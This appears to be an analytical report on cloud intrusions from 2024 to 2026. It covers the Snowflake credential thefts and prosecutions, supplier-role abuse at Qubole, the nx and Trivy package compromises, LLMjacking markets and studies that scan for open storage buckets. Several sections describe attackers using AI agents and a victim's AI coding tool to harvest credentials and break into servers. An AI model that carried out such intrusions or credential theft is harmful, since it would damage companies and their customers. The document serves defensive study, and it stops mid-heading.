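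The volume of data taken was a better sign of theft than at Capital One. If each of the 50 billion records took up 50 bytes, which is a guess, they would total 2.5 terabytes before compression, and prosecutors describe the campaign's total in terabytes. But the data could go straight from Snowflake's servers to the thieves. A customer that monitored only the traffic leaving its own offices and data centres would have missed the theft, and would have needed alerts or an egress limit inside Snowflake. The same applies to anything a company keeps with an outside provider, including an AI developer's training data.

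Mandiant had told Snowflake about the campaign in May, but Moucka allegedly still had access to the healthcare company's instance on about 1 June. Notifying customers evidently did not shut the thieves out straight away. Each customer had to receive the warning, work out which logins were at risk and disable them, and a group with a stock of working passwords could steal from other customers in the meantime.

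### Known victims, and the number 165

AT&T is almost certainly the telecommunications company in the table. According to The Hacker News, it confirmed in July 2024 that thieves had taken records of calls and texts for nearly all its mobile customers. The records covered 1 May to 31 October 2022, so most were close to two years old when the group copied them. They showed who had contacted whom, but not the content of calls or messages. According to Fortune (2025), FBI leaders warned that the theft could expose communications between agents and secret sources.

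Live Nation Entertainment and Advance Auto Parts also disclosed that they were affected, according to Fortune. Live Nation owns Ticketmaster, which fits the description of the entertainment company. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the breach involved about 560 million Ticketmaster users. It also lists the retailer Neiman Marcus, the bank Santander, the loan marketplace LendingTree and one of the largest school districts in the United States among the victims. Several of these are big companies with professional security staff, so missing controls were a problem at large companies too.

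The number of organisations whose data was stolen is uncertain. In June 2024, Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reported that Mandiant and Snowflake had notified 165 organisations that they were potentially exposed. Some coverage almost immediately presented this as a count of thefts. Pernet (2024), in *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion*, wrote that the group had copied data from about 165 organisations' instances, and Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* also treated them all as compromised.

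Prosecutors have since adopted the higher reading. The October 2024 indictment alleged thefts from at least 10 organisations. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider* said the group had compromised the data of at least 165 customers, though a senior official quoted in it said "over 150". The FBI may have confirmed each case in the two years between. Prosecutors may also have taken the figure from the notifications, since it would be a coincidence if all the organisations that were warned, and no others, had lost data. Ten is a safe minimum, and the true number is probably well above that.

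Snowflake had more than 9,820 customers in 2024, according to CyberMaterial, so 165 would be under 2% of them. That share is little evidence of how well the other 98% had protected themselves. Some had presumably turned on MFA. Others may have had the same weaknesses but escaped because the group never got their passwords or went after richer targets first. Nobody has published a count of equally weak accounts that escaped attack.

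### How far to trust Mandiant's account

Mandiant compared thefts from many separate companies and found the same cause each time. Such a comparison isn't possible in a court case about one theft, such as the one at Capital One, where some details are still in doubt. If the group had been using an undiscovered flaw in Snowflake's software, at least some of the victims should have had strong, recently changed credentials with no history of theft, but Mandiant reported no such case.

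Mandiant was also helping its client Snowflake respond to the thefts when it reported that the fault was the customers'. Snowflake's reputation depended on whether the fault was in its software or in its customers' settings. Outsiders can't check the finding against the evidence because the logs are private and Mandiant did not name its cases.

The criminal case provides a partial check on Mandiant's account. The FBI ran its own investigation, and a grand jury in Seattle charged two men with using stolen credentials to get into the instances. One has pleaded guilty. Prosecutors had no obvious reason to protect Snowflake, and a case against someone who had hacked a major cloud company's software would have been at least as good for them. The two accounts are not fully independent, because prosecutors worked with some of the same victims and may have relied on Mandiant for some technical details.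 Together, they still make stolen passwords by far the most likely cause.

### The ransoms

The group made money by threatening to publish or sell stolen data. According to the indictment, it collected 36 bitcoin, then worth about $2.5 million, from at least three victims. KrebsOnSecurity's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026) puts AT&T's payment at $370,000, which would mean the other victims paid more than $2 million in total. The group also advertised stolen data on criminal forums, sometimes for millions of dollars.

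These sums are small for the amount of data stolen. The Justice Department estimates that the victim companies lost more than $9.5 million, not counting the losses of their customers, who number at least 100 million people. The break-ins were cheap enough that ordinary criminals could rob some of the largest companies in the world for a modest return. A thief who wanted the data itself, such as a foreign intelligence service, could have bought the same passwords and would have had no reason to send a ransom note.

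AT&T paid the thieves in May 2024 to delete its data, but from August to October the group demanded more money to keep the same records private. In November, after the police had arrested one member, another posted what he claimed were the call logs of Donald Trump, then president-elect, and Kamala Harris, then vice president. The victim of a data theft cannot confirm that every copy has been deleted. An AI lab whose weights had been stolen would have the same problem, because anyone with a copy of the weights could make more.

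### The prosecutions

Prosecutors have tied three men to the thefts. Connor Riley Moucka, a Canadian who used the name "Judische", was arrested in Ontario on 30 October 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Connor Riley Moucka and John Erin Binns* records that he agreed to his extradition in March 2025 and pleaded not guilty that July. On 5 August 2026, about ten weeks before his trial was due to start, he changed his plea to guilty of computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and a related conspiracy. He had personally made at least $495,000. The court is due to sentence him on 27 October 2026. The identity theft count carries a minimum of two years in prison, and the others a maximum of 30.

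John Erin Binns, an American living in Turkey, is charged in the same indictment. Turkish police arrested him in May 2024, according to SecurityWeek, and Fortune reported in February 2025 that he was in a Turkish prison. He was still not in American custody in early August 2026. The charges against him are unproven. The United States also wants him over a 2021 breach at the phone company T-Mobile that exposed the personal information of at least 76 million customers.

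The third man, Cameron John Wagenius, was a U.S. Army soldier in South Korea when he took part. He posted the claimed Trump and Harris records under the name "Kiberphant0m". On 25 September 2026, a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison and ordered him to pay $294,978 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026). His case overlaps with the Snowflake thefts but also covers other attacks on phone companies, so not all of its facts are evidence about Snowflake. Help Net Security's *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts* (2026) reports that his group also collected logins with a hacking tool he had helped develop.

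### Whether Snowflake should have required more

Snowflake's defence is that nobody broke its software. The thieves logged in with real passwords, and the customers had chosen not to use the protections available to them. The evidence so far supports this, but the indictment also lists the software provider as a victim. It alleges that Moucka and Binns had access to the provider's networks between about 17 April and 24 May 2024 and searched its own instance. Snowflake had said in June 2024 that someone used a former employee's credentials to enter demonstration accounts, which held no sensitive data and were not connected to its main systems. The two descriptions may refer to the same events. Either way, prosecutors attribute the thefts from customers to stolen credentials and do not allege that the thieves reached those customers through Snowflake's network.

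The case against Snowflake is that a company holding billions of sensitive records for thousands of clients should never have accepted a password alone, whatever the clients preferred. Snowflake could protect all of its customers by changing what its login page accepted, while each customer could protect only itself. The senators made much the same argument about Amazon's metadata service after the Capital One breach, but it is stronger here. Amazon could point to a customer's broken firewall as the start of the attack, whereas nothing was broken at Snowflake. Its customers had kept a supported option, by default or by choice. Since big banks and phone companies all failed to turn on the more secure setting, it was a poor one to leave optional.

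Snowflake may have been slow to require MFA because some customers run programs that log in with passwords. Those programs stop working once the provider refuses passwords, so their owners need time to rewrite them. That is a good reason to phase in the change, but a weaker reason for still letting human users log in without a second factor in 2024.

Snowflake has since moved most of the way to the critics' position. It has required MFA by default for human users of accounts created since October 2024, and gave older accounts longer to comply. The Hacker News, which checked the company's documentation on 6 August 2026, found that the last phase was to run from August to October, one account at a time, though KrebsOnSecurity wrote in September that MFA was already mandatory on all accounts. Only when that phase ends, more than two years after the thefts, does Snowflake refuse a password alone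 from every remaining user, including programs. Trial accounts are exempt, as are reader accounts, which customers use to share data with outsiders.

The civil lawsuits, unlike the criminal cases, are about whether Snowflake or its clients owe anything to the people whose records the group took. In October 2024, a panel of federal judges combined those lawsuits in a single court in Montana.

Under the new rule, programs also need another way to authenticate. Most will use keys and tokens, which are much harder to guess than passwords and aren't reused on other websites. A thief can still copy them from wherever the program, or the supplier that runs it, stores them.

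## Incident reports of 2025 and 2026: suppliers, software keys and automated attackers

Qubole runs data processing and machine-learning jobs in its customers' AWS accounts. In October 2026, a thief used two of Qubole's identities to enter those accounts and copy files. The thief did not need any employee's password, because the customers had given Qubole's software access and AWS could not distinguish the thief from the software. MFA rarely protects machine identities, so as more companies require it for people, thieves have more reason to target software instead.

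Three cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough published detail to follow from entry to loss.

| | Qubole's customers | A client of Mandiant | A victim studied by Sysdig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 to 26 October 2026 | 2025, after a software package compromise in August | 28 November 2025 |
| Entry | Two identities in a supplier's AWS account | Malware on a developer's computer | Keys left in public buckets |
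| Credential | Temporary credentials for roles that trusted the supplier | A GitHub token, then temporary credentials for a deployment role | A long-lived access key |
| Permission that mattered | Reading buckets and stored secrets | Creating new roles | Changing the code of a program with administrator rights |
| Loss | Files and secrets from over a dozen organisations | Copied files, deleted servers and databases, published code | Use of AI models and a rented machine with AI chips |
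| Time | 100 secrets collected in seven minutes | Under 72 hours to administrator rights | About eight minutes to administrator rights |

### Qubole's forgotten roles

*Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026), published by the cloud security company Wiz, gives the fullest account of the Qubole thefts. Sentra, a data security firm, noticed suspicious activity in several of its customers' accounts and told Wiz, which investigated with Sentra and Mandiant.

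Each customer had created a role with a trust policy that let Qubole's AWS account assume it, typically only if the request included an external ID. The thief requested these roles from AWS in the same way Qubole's software did.

The first requests came on 14 October from an address belonging to Mullvad, a service that hides its users' addresses. From the next day, most came from a server at the hosting company OVH. On 18 October the thief started using a second Qubole identity and entered several customers' accounts in quick succession. According to Morrow and colleagues, every request they attributed to the thief included an external ID and succeeded. The thief probably found the IDs in Qubole's systems, since Qubole needs them for its own requests.

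In most of the affected accounts that Wiz observed, the roles were otherwise idle in October, and the thief's requests for them were the only ones from Qubole's account. Some victims had stopped using Qubole without revoking its access, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Qubole* (2026).

Once inside, the thief listed the customer's storage, databases, servers, roles and encryption keys, then searched for secrets. The thief found some in AWS's two services for storing secrets and settings, and others in the settings of Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. The thief tested these with TruffleHog, an open-source tool that checks whether a credential still works. For an AWS key, the tool sends AWS a request to identify the key's owner, which needs no permissions and so works for any valid key. The thief also tried credentials for Entra ID and Okta, two services that companies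 use to manage logins.

These secrets belonged to the customers, so deleting the Qubole role may not shut the thief out. The victim also has to replace every secret the role could read.

The thief then listed the buckets, looked through their contents and downloaded files from whatever buckets each role could read, in some cases taking entire buckets in one session. Morrow and colleagues saw no sign of a search for particular data. Some victims may never find out exactly what they lost, because AWS's log of account management records that somebody took on a role and listed buckets, but not which files they read. The customer has to turn on separate logging for that.

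The number of victims is uncertain. *Over a Dozen Organizations Hit in Qubole Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) puts it at more than a dozen. Sentra counted dozens and said one victim had lost millions of files, according to Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii*. Both counts can be true, because a security company sees mainly its own clients. Qubole could probably produce a better count from its own records, but reporters at the news site BleepingComputer found no public statement from the company, according to AndreyEx's *Хакеры используют доверенный доступ к AWS для взлома нескольких облачных сред*.

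It is also unclear how the thief got Qubole's credentials. Only the thief used the first identity in the affected accounts, so it may have been an old one that Qubole had stopped using, or one that the thief created. Qubole also used the second for its normal traffic. Wiz found one hint of other operations, a disk image on the thief's server that was apparently designed to start up a victim's computer remotely, take commands for 90 minutes and then restart it, erasing the evidence. Wiz has not found any computer that ran the image.

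Amazon said on 11 November that its services had worked normally and that the customers had set up the roles themselves. This is accurate, and it makes the case hard to defend against. Each customer had reasonably decided to trust a supplier, and the customer's security then depended on how well that supplier protected its own credentials.

### Why such roles outlive the contract

When a customer stops paying a supplier or declines to renew the contract, the supplier's role stays in the customer's AWS account until somebody deletes it. That person may work in another department and never hear that the contract has ended. An idle role costs nothing and causes no errors, while deleting one carries a small risk of breaking something, so an engineer who finds an unfamiliar role has a reason to leave it alone.

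Customers could put an end date in the trust policy, since AWS allows rules that depend on the time, so that closing the role doesn't rely on anyone's memory. If the customer renewed the contract but forgot to change the date, the supplier's software would stop working and somebody would complain, which is much less harmful than leaving the role open for years.

A role that is still in use needs other limits. Morrow and colleagues give a typical trust policy that names the supplier's whole account, so the supplier decides which of its identities may use the role. A customer could instead name only the identity that the supplier's software normally uses. This would probably have blocked the first Qubole identity, but not the second, which the software was also using.

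Restricting access by network address would have worked better here. Qubole's normal traffic under the second identity came from AWS servers, while the thief's requests came from Mullvad and OVH. A trust policy that accepted only Qubole's own addresses would have refused the thief's requests, though this works only if the supplier keeps its addresses stable. A rule that accepted any AWS address would be much weaker, because anyone can rent a server there.

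Narrow permissions would have reduced the loss even if all of this failed, as they would have at Capital One. A supplier that processes one dataset needs to read the buckets that hold it and perhaps write results to another, but it rarely needs to read every secret in the account.

### From a developer's token to the whole account

Outside access extends beyond contracted suppliers, because most software companies also let the website that hosts their code make changes in their cloud accounts. Google Cloud describes a 2025 intrusion in which a group it calls UNC6426 used this access.

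The attack began with nx, a popular free package that programmers use to build software. On 24 August 2025, an unknown group added malicious code to it. An employee of the victim, which Google does not name, later opened a code editor with an nx plugin. The plugin updated itself and ran the malware, which stole the employee's GitHub token (a credential that lets a program act as that user on GitHub) and posted it in a public GitHub repository. The malware also used an AI tool already installed on the computer to search for files likely to contain secrets.

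Somebody used the token to get into the company's GitHub account later that day. Two days after the infection, UNC6426 searched the account and obtained the credentials of a machine identity. On the third day, the group used that identity to enter the company's AWS account.

The company had linked GitHub to AWS with *OpenID Connect*, a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. When new code is ready, a job on GitHub requests a role from AWS. GitHub confirms which job made the request, and AWS issues temporary credentials if the role's trust policy accepts that job. The company doesn't have to store an AWS access key on GitHub, which removes one common way to lose a key. But anyone who can start a job that the trust policy accepts can get new credentials whenever they want, so a breach of the GitHub account can also expose the AWS account.

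The role UNC6426 obtained was meant for installing and updating software, but it could also create new roles with any permissions. Less than 72 hours after the token was stolen, the group used it to create a role with full administrator rights. The group then read files in the company's buckets, shut down working servers and databases, decrypted application keys, and made all of the company's private code public. The company detected the intrusion three days after the infection and quickly removed the group, but much of the damage had already been done.

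Google recommends letting a deployment role update existing systems but not create new roles, and requiring a second person's approval to create an administrator. Either rule would have left UNC6426 with access to the account but no easy way to take it over. The group could still have done whatever the deployment role allowed, which might have included replacing the company's software with its own.

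It is unclear whether the people who poisoned nx were part of UNC6426. The malware posted stolen tokens where anyone could find them, so UNC6426 could have used them without having poisoned nx. The malware also used the victim's AI tool. The software security firm Socket, quoted in The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026), says this makes detection harder because the malicious instructions are ordinary sentences, not recognisable computer code.

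### More packages, tokens and old keys

A similar theft in March 2026 used Trivy, an open-source program that companies run to check their software for security flaws. Wiz's *Tracking TeamPCP* reports that somebody was testing secrets stolen through Trivy on 19 March, hours after the first malware went out. The speed suggests that the people who compromised Trivy also tested the secrets, though Wiz could not rule out that they had shared them with others.

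LiteLLM, a package that routes a company's requests to AI models, was also compromised, reportedly affecting about 2,500 organisations. That figure warrants the same caution as the 165 in the Snowflake case, because some of those organisations may have installed the poisoned package without losing a credential, or lost credentials that nobody ever used. But a program like LiteLLM is a good target because it needs working keys to the AI services it connects to.

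Suppliers of online applications hold another kind of machine credential, the *OAuth token*, which lets one application act inside another on a customer's behalf. According to Google Cloud, a group it calls UNC6395 stole tokens for Drift, a Salesloft application, and used them to export data in bulk from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records. Other thieves did something similar with tokens for Gainsight. As at Qubole, the stolen credentials let thieves reach many customers' data through one supplier, and the requests looked like ordinary use of an approved application.

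Snowflake's customers also kept losing data. Google reports that UNC3944, a group known for phoning IT help desks and posing as employees, copied data from Snowflake databases directly to its own S3 buckets to avoid detection. A victim monitoring only its office network would have missed the transfer, as in the 2024 thefts.

In late 2025, an intruder used AWS access keys to break into the systems of one of Mandiant's clients. Investigators suspect the keys had leaked in a 2022 breach at a password management company. If so, the keys remained valid for about three years after the leak, nearly as long as the oldest of the Snowflake passwords.

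### Administrator rights in eight minutes

Sysdig, a cloud security company, studied an attack in which the thief moved far faster than UNC6426. The victim had left AWS access keys in public buckets. @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026) dates the attack to 28 November 2025 and says the buckets held reference documents for AI models to consult. The buckets' names followed the conventions of common AI tools, and the thief seems to have searched for such names.

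The keys belonged to a user with limited rights, but these included changing the code of existing Lambda functions. A function runs with its own role's permissions, and one of the victim's functions had far more than the user did. The thief rewrote that function's code three times, until it produced credentials for a user with administrator rights, about eight minutes after the attack began.

The thief went on to use 19 identities, according to Sysdig. Sysdig seems to have counted each role session separately, since @IT lists five users and six roles, with the roles used in 14 sessions. The thief also created a new administrator as a way back in. After checking that the victim did not log its use of Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models, the thief ran several models there at the victim's expense. The thief tried five times to rent a machine with some of the most powerful AI chips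 Amazon offers, but none was available, and then succeeded in renting an older type of machine.

Sysdig thinks an AI model wrote much of the attack code and helped make decisions during the attack. The code had comments in Serbian and unusually thorough error handling. It referred to a GitHub repository that does not exist and tried to enter AWS accounts with made-up IDs such as 123456789012. That ID is weak evidence, because Amazon's documentation uses it in examples and a careless human could have copied it. The nonexistent repository is better evidence, since AI models often invent plausible names. A prepared script could also explain the attack's speed, but the three rewrites suggest that a person or a model was adapting the code during the attack.

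cloudmagazin (2026) calls the eight-minute case an outlier that depended on long-lived keys and a function with administrator rights it should not have had. Amazon said that its services had operated as designed and blamed misconfigured buckets, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. The speed is still worrying for a company with the same mistakes. An alert that a person reads after ten minutes would have been too late to stop the thief from becoming an administrator, so the useful protections are those set up before an attack: keeping keys out of public buckets and preventing ordinary users from rewriting a function that has administrator rights.

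### How much of an attack runs itself

Mandiant investigated a larger automated campaign in the second quarter of 2026. An intruder who had broken into one organisation's cloud account used an AI coding chatbot and a set of instructions to plan, build and run a mass search for other organisations' credentials. The search collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The AI agents fixed problems as they arose and changed internet addresses without help. Because they ran on the breached organisation's servers, their traffic came from a legitimate company.

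Google also found an exposed server where someone was sorting and testing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Collecting credentials on this scale used to require infostealers on many people's computers. Software that searches other companies' servers can find machine credentials directly, which often have broader permissions than one employee's login.

According to IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes*, Amazon uncovered a campaign in September 2026 in which attackers gave AI agents lists of university addresses and told them to gain control of the servers. Amazon linked the attackers to China with moderate confidence. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and exploited it in about 11 minutes. On another server, used for AI work, they tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords over six hours without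 getting in. They also spent about 16 hours on a database without success.

The agents were quick when they found a flaw, but persistence didn't help them guess a strong password. An attacker with a stolen credential doesn't have to guess, and the fastest cases, at Qubole's customers and at the victim Sysdig described, both began with working credentials.

Researchers disagree about how autonomous attacks have become. In September 2026, Google said it had not yet observed criminals using fully autonomous attacks against real targets. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers* (2026) describes a July case, JadePuffer, in which an AI agent reportedly broke into a server and carried out a ransomware attack by itself. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as fully autonomous, since a person still has to choose the goal and start the agent.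 Google may also have changed its view. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

### The resale of stolen AI access

The attacker in Sysdig's case used the victim's account to run AI models, a practice that security companies call *LLMjacking* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). A year later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published with Mandiant on 2 November, described underground markets for stolen AI access and victims with bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

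Some criminals break into companies, and others run services that pool the stolen access and sell it to subscribers. One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for what it claims is unlimited use of the most advanced models, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. A comparable legitimate subscription would cost between $100 and $250, so Google thinks the service can make a profit only by using stolen keys. One of Jet Night's key suppliers made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, about 17 a second, and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars.

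Attackers usually got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a GitHub token, an active session token or a machine identity's key. One group collected keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to trigger an alert. Another, UNC6993, set up a fake sign-up page for a group of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained a live token, which let the attackers bypass both the password and MFA.

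A company can receive such a bill even if it doesn't use AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had the AI services switched off and the intruder turned them on. This required permission to enable new services, which most programs and employees do not need. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an attacker who got around the rate limits on each machine identity by repeatedly creating and deleting identities. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole account.

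Companies that host AI software for others may be particularly attractive targets because some hold many customers' keys. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, list nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026, and they added three more by 3 November. They say the attacks led to large-scale LLMjacking.

In LLMjacking, a thief uses a stolen key to send requests to a model and receive its answers, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider or the victim can end the theft by cancelling the key, and Jet Night has announced several outages that were probably due to this. Cancelling a key would not stop a thief from using copied weights. A thief could train an imitation on a large number of answers, but it would be a different and usually weaker model.

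The same kinds of credentials can sometimes be used to steal the models themselves. Google's September report also mentioned thefts of proprietary models, source code and research from organisations in healthcare, government, media and technology, according to SecurityBrief US. Whether a thief can copy a model or only use it depends on the stolen identity's permissions. A customer's key for a model service can only send requests, but a machine identity that loads the model onto servers must be able to read the weights.

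### What the statistics count

Google Cloud published two seemingly contradictory sets of figures on how cloud intrusions began in the second half of 2025. Software flaws accounted for 44.5% of intrusions into Google's own cloud, but 2% of the cloud incidents that Mandiant handled on any provider's systems.

The first set covers Google Cloud customers. Software flaws rose from 2.9% of these intrusions in the first half of the year, while weak or absent credentials fell by about 20 points, to 27.2%. Google suggests that its safer default settings may have closed off the easier routes, an explanation it has an interest in promoting. A single serious flaw can also account for many intrusions. In 2025 attackers exploited one in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, within about 48 hours of its disclosure. Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1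 2026) Is Out!* (2026), a blog post by someone involved in releasing the report, also warns against assuming that AI caused the change, since there may be plenty of more mundane explanations.

Google describes this data as a subset of the activity it observed, and the subset may be small. The percentages for the first half of 2025 exactly match 16, 10, 4 and 1 cases out of 34, and those for the second half fit a total of 81, but larger totals could give the same percentages. If this guess is right, software flaws rose from 1 of 34 cases to 36 of 81, which is too big a change to be chance. Misconfiguration would have fallen from 10 of 34 cases to 17 of 81, and a drop of that size in such small samples could easily be chance.

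Mandiant's set covers incidents it investigated or monitored for clients. Identity problems contributed to initial access in 83% of them. Attackers got in through stolen human or machine credentials in 21% of cases, compromised third-party relationships in another 21%, phone calls in 17% and deceptive emails in 12%. Misconfiguration accounted for only 7%, as did malicious insiders.

The two sets probably differ because they cover different victims. Cloud providers often see automated attacks that install cryptocurrency miners on unpatched servers, but the victims can often deal with these without hiring Mandiant. A company is more likely to call in investigators after losing customer data. Mandiant's figures also include online applications such as Salesforce, where the customer has no server software to patch. They leave out companies that couldn't afford such a firm or never noticed the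 theft. One compromised supplier can also bring Mandiant many clients, so the 21% for third parties may reflect a few large campaigns.

Mandiant's sample is the better guide to data theft. Attackers targeted data in 73% of its cases. In 45% of the cases, they took data without immediately demanding money, so the victims had no ransom note to alert them. In one case, intruders linked to Iran used stolen credentials and malware to keep their access for more than two years, and took nearly a terabyte of the company's own data.

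Data for 2026 are more limited. The security company Darktrace reported in August that in the first half of the year attackers went beyond people's account credentials and also targeted machine identities, delegated access and software suppliers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This fits the Qubole and Trivy cases, but Darktrace sells products that detect such attacks. Its examples also come from its own customers, so they can't be used to estimate what share of intrusions now begin with a machine's credential.

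## Internet-wide scans: how common open buckets and leaked keys are

Researchers scan the internet for buckets and keys that any stranger could use, including those that don't appear in court cases or incident reports because no one has noticed a theft. Scans found 535,480 open buckets in March 2026, and 64,024 AWS access keys that had surfaced in public over four years and still worked when a scanner found them. How much danger these represent depends on where the researchers looked and what they counted.

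### Finding a bucket that no directory lists

A scanner looking for ordinary servers can try every IPv4 address, since there are only about four billion. Buckets are harder to find because their owners choose the names. APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024) explains that no public database of S3 names exists, so an outsider has to guess a name exactly. *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of possible names at roughly 1 followed by 101 zeros, which is too many to try.

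Researchers can guess bucket names from words and abbreviations, or collect them from links in web pages and published code. They can also search *passive DNS* data, which are records of web address lookups kept by some companies. These records can reveal bucket names because a bucket's name is part of its web address, which a computer has to look up before connecting.

Anyone can test a bucket name by sending S3 one request without a credential. S3 returns one error if the bucket doesn't exist and a different one if it exists but the public can't list it. If the public can list it, S3 returns the names of its files. Most studies call such a bucket "public" or "open".

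Listing, reading and writing are separate permissions, though. A stranger may be able to see a file's name but not open it. In other buckets, strangers can't list the files but can open one if they know its full address. Most scans would count such a bucket as private.

### The first broad scan of S3

Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, used all of these methods between February and June of that year. They generated 8.6 million names from short letter combinations, English words and small alterations such as a dropped letter. They included the alterations because people often change a name that is already taken. About 1.5% of the guesses matched a real bucket, 132,686 in total. Passive DNS found another 105,307, and searching web pages added only 2,468.

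Of these 240,461 buckets, strangers could list the contents of 34,145, or 14.2%. To check whether the files were readable, the researchers sampled up to 30 at random from each bucket and requested only their headers from S3, without opening any. They found readable files in 27,492 buckets. They could also write to 6,599 buckets, which they tested by leaving a note warning the owner.

A bucket that anyone can write to is dangerous even if it contains nothing secret. The researchers found 39 websites that loaded code or documents from such buckets, so an attacker could have used the sites to send malware to visitors.

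The listable buckets held 5.3 billion files, more than half of them .jpg images. Database exports appeared in 249 of the readable buckets and backup files in 169, under 1% in each case. Most of the buckets probably held files meant to be public, such as pictures for a website.

The 14.2% is a share of the buckets the researchers found. It may be too high for S3 as a whole, because a bucket that serves a busy website generates many lookups and is likely to appear in passive DNS, while a bucket that one program uses for nightly backups might never appear there. Calculating the share for all buckets would require a complete list, which only Amazon has.

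### Names that were harder to guess

Cable and colleagues thought earlier scans had missed much of the problem by looking for easily guessed names. They treated bucket names like passwords, since people invent both and tend to follow habits when they do. In a sample from passive DNS, the search engine Bing and GitHub, 60% of bucket names contained at least one recognisable word or other known term. "Prod" and "test" were among the most common parts, and five arrangements of known and random parts accounted for 60% of all names.

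Their program, Stratosphere, learned these naming habits from the sample. The most successful version split each name into pieces, such as a word, a hyphen and a number, and recorded how often each arrangement and each piece occurred. It then built new names with similar frequencies. After many rounds, about 2.5% of its guesses were right. It still did poorly on names with long random strings, which follow no pattern it could learn.

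Public buckets that exposed sensitive files, or that let strangers change files or permissions, were twice as likely as other public buckets to have hard-to-guess names, possibly because people give websites short, memorable names and internal backups long, descriptive ones. If so, a scan limited to easy names would find mostly harmless buckets.

Combining Stratosphere's results with every other source gave 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. Strangers could list the files in about 173,000 of them, or 8%. The paper prints 13%, which does not match its own totals. In 10.6% of the public buckets, file names suggested sensitive contents such as private keys, database exports or backups. Cable and colleagues say this is 5.3 times the rate in earlier work.

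The comparison with the 2018 method is less reliable than the finding about names. Continella and colleagues had not published all of their program's settings, so Cable and colleagues chose their own when they rebuilt it. More than 99% of the names their copy found had only three or four characters. In the original study, under 4% of the successful guesses came from trying every combination of three or four characters, so the copy evidently behaved differently. The original sample also drew nearly half of its buckets from passive DNS, which contains many hard-to-guess names. The 2018 scan probably missed many buckets, but it is unclear how many.

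File names are also weak evidence that a bucket was exposed by mistake. Some cases are clear, such as the travel agency's bucket where Cable and colleagues found more than 8,000 travel documents, including passports. But a database export could hold customer records or sample data for a programming course. Researchers avoid opening such files for good ethical reasons, so they can't tell whether most of the buckets they count were made public on purpose.

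Scans also reveal little about whether anyone has copied the files, because any download logs are inside the owner's account. The closest evidence is from Cable and colleagues, who found notes in 4,769 public buckets, about 3% of the total, from strangers warning the owners that anyone could write there. About 46% of those owners kept uploading files, apparently without noticing the notes. Visitors who only read files leave nothing for a later scan to find, so strangers have probably discovered far more than 3% of these buckets.

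### What owners do after a warning

El Yadmani, Gadyatskaya and Zhauniarovich (2025), in *The File That Contained the Keys Has Been Removed*, looked for working secrets in open buckets and then notified the owners. They used GrayhatWarfare, a search engine for open buckets, which listed 453,296 of them across four providers in January 2024. Over 48 days, they downloaded about 9 million files from these buckets, limited to ten file types that programmers use for code and settings.

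After removing duplicates, they searched for text that matched the format of a known type of key or password. They then checked each match with the service that issued it, using requests that showed whether it was valid without changing anything. They found 215 working secrets, including 100 for AWS and 32 for Google's cloud.

Only 192 of about 5.3 million distinct files contained working secrets. However, one AWS key from a government organisation's bucket opened 230 other buckets. Another secret gave access to the control panel of an organisation's security software, where an intruder could have switched off the defences. Because a single file can expose so much, the low rate is not very reassuring. It is also a minimum, since the researchers ignored most file types and any secret they could not test safely.

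They identified the owners in 160 cases and notified them through CSIRT.global, a volunteer security organisation in the Netherlands. Five months later, owners had taken some action in 95 cases, more than half within about a day of the warning, and nothing had changed in the other 65.

In 25 of the 95 repairs, the owner hid the file or bucket but did not cancel the secret, so anyone who had already copied it could keep using it. Owners cancelled the secret in the other 70, or 44% of all 160 cases. El Yadmani and colleagues suggest that owners are reluctant to cancel a secret because several working systems may depend on it, and cancelling it without finding them all could shut them down.

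In the government organisation's case, the owner blocked access to the file the day after the warning, but six days later it was public again. The researchers suspect that an automatic process had uploaded it with the wrong permissions. A month after that, the owner had blocked the file again but still had not cancelled the key.

These responses are better evidence of intent than file names, since an owner who closes a file after a warning presumably did not mean to publish it. The 65 cases with no response are harder to interpret, because the email may have landed in a spam folder, the company may have closed, or the secret may have been a decoy. The researchers could not identify an owner for another 50 secrets, so they told the cloud providers. Only Amazon had replied by the time they submitted the paper, and it said that fixing such problems was the customer's responsibility.

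### The count of May 2026

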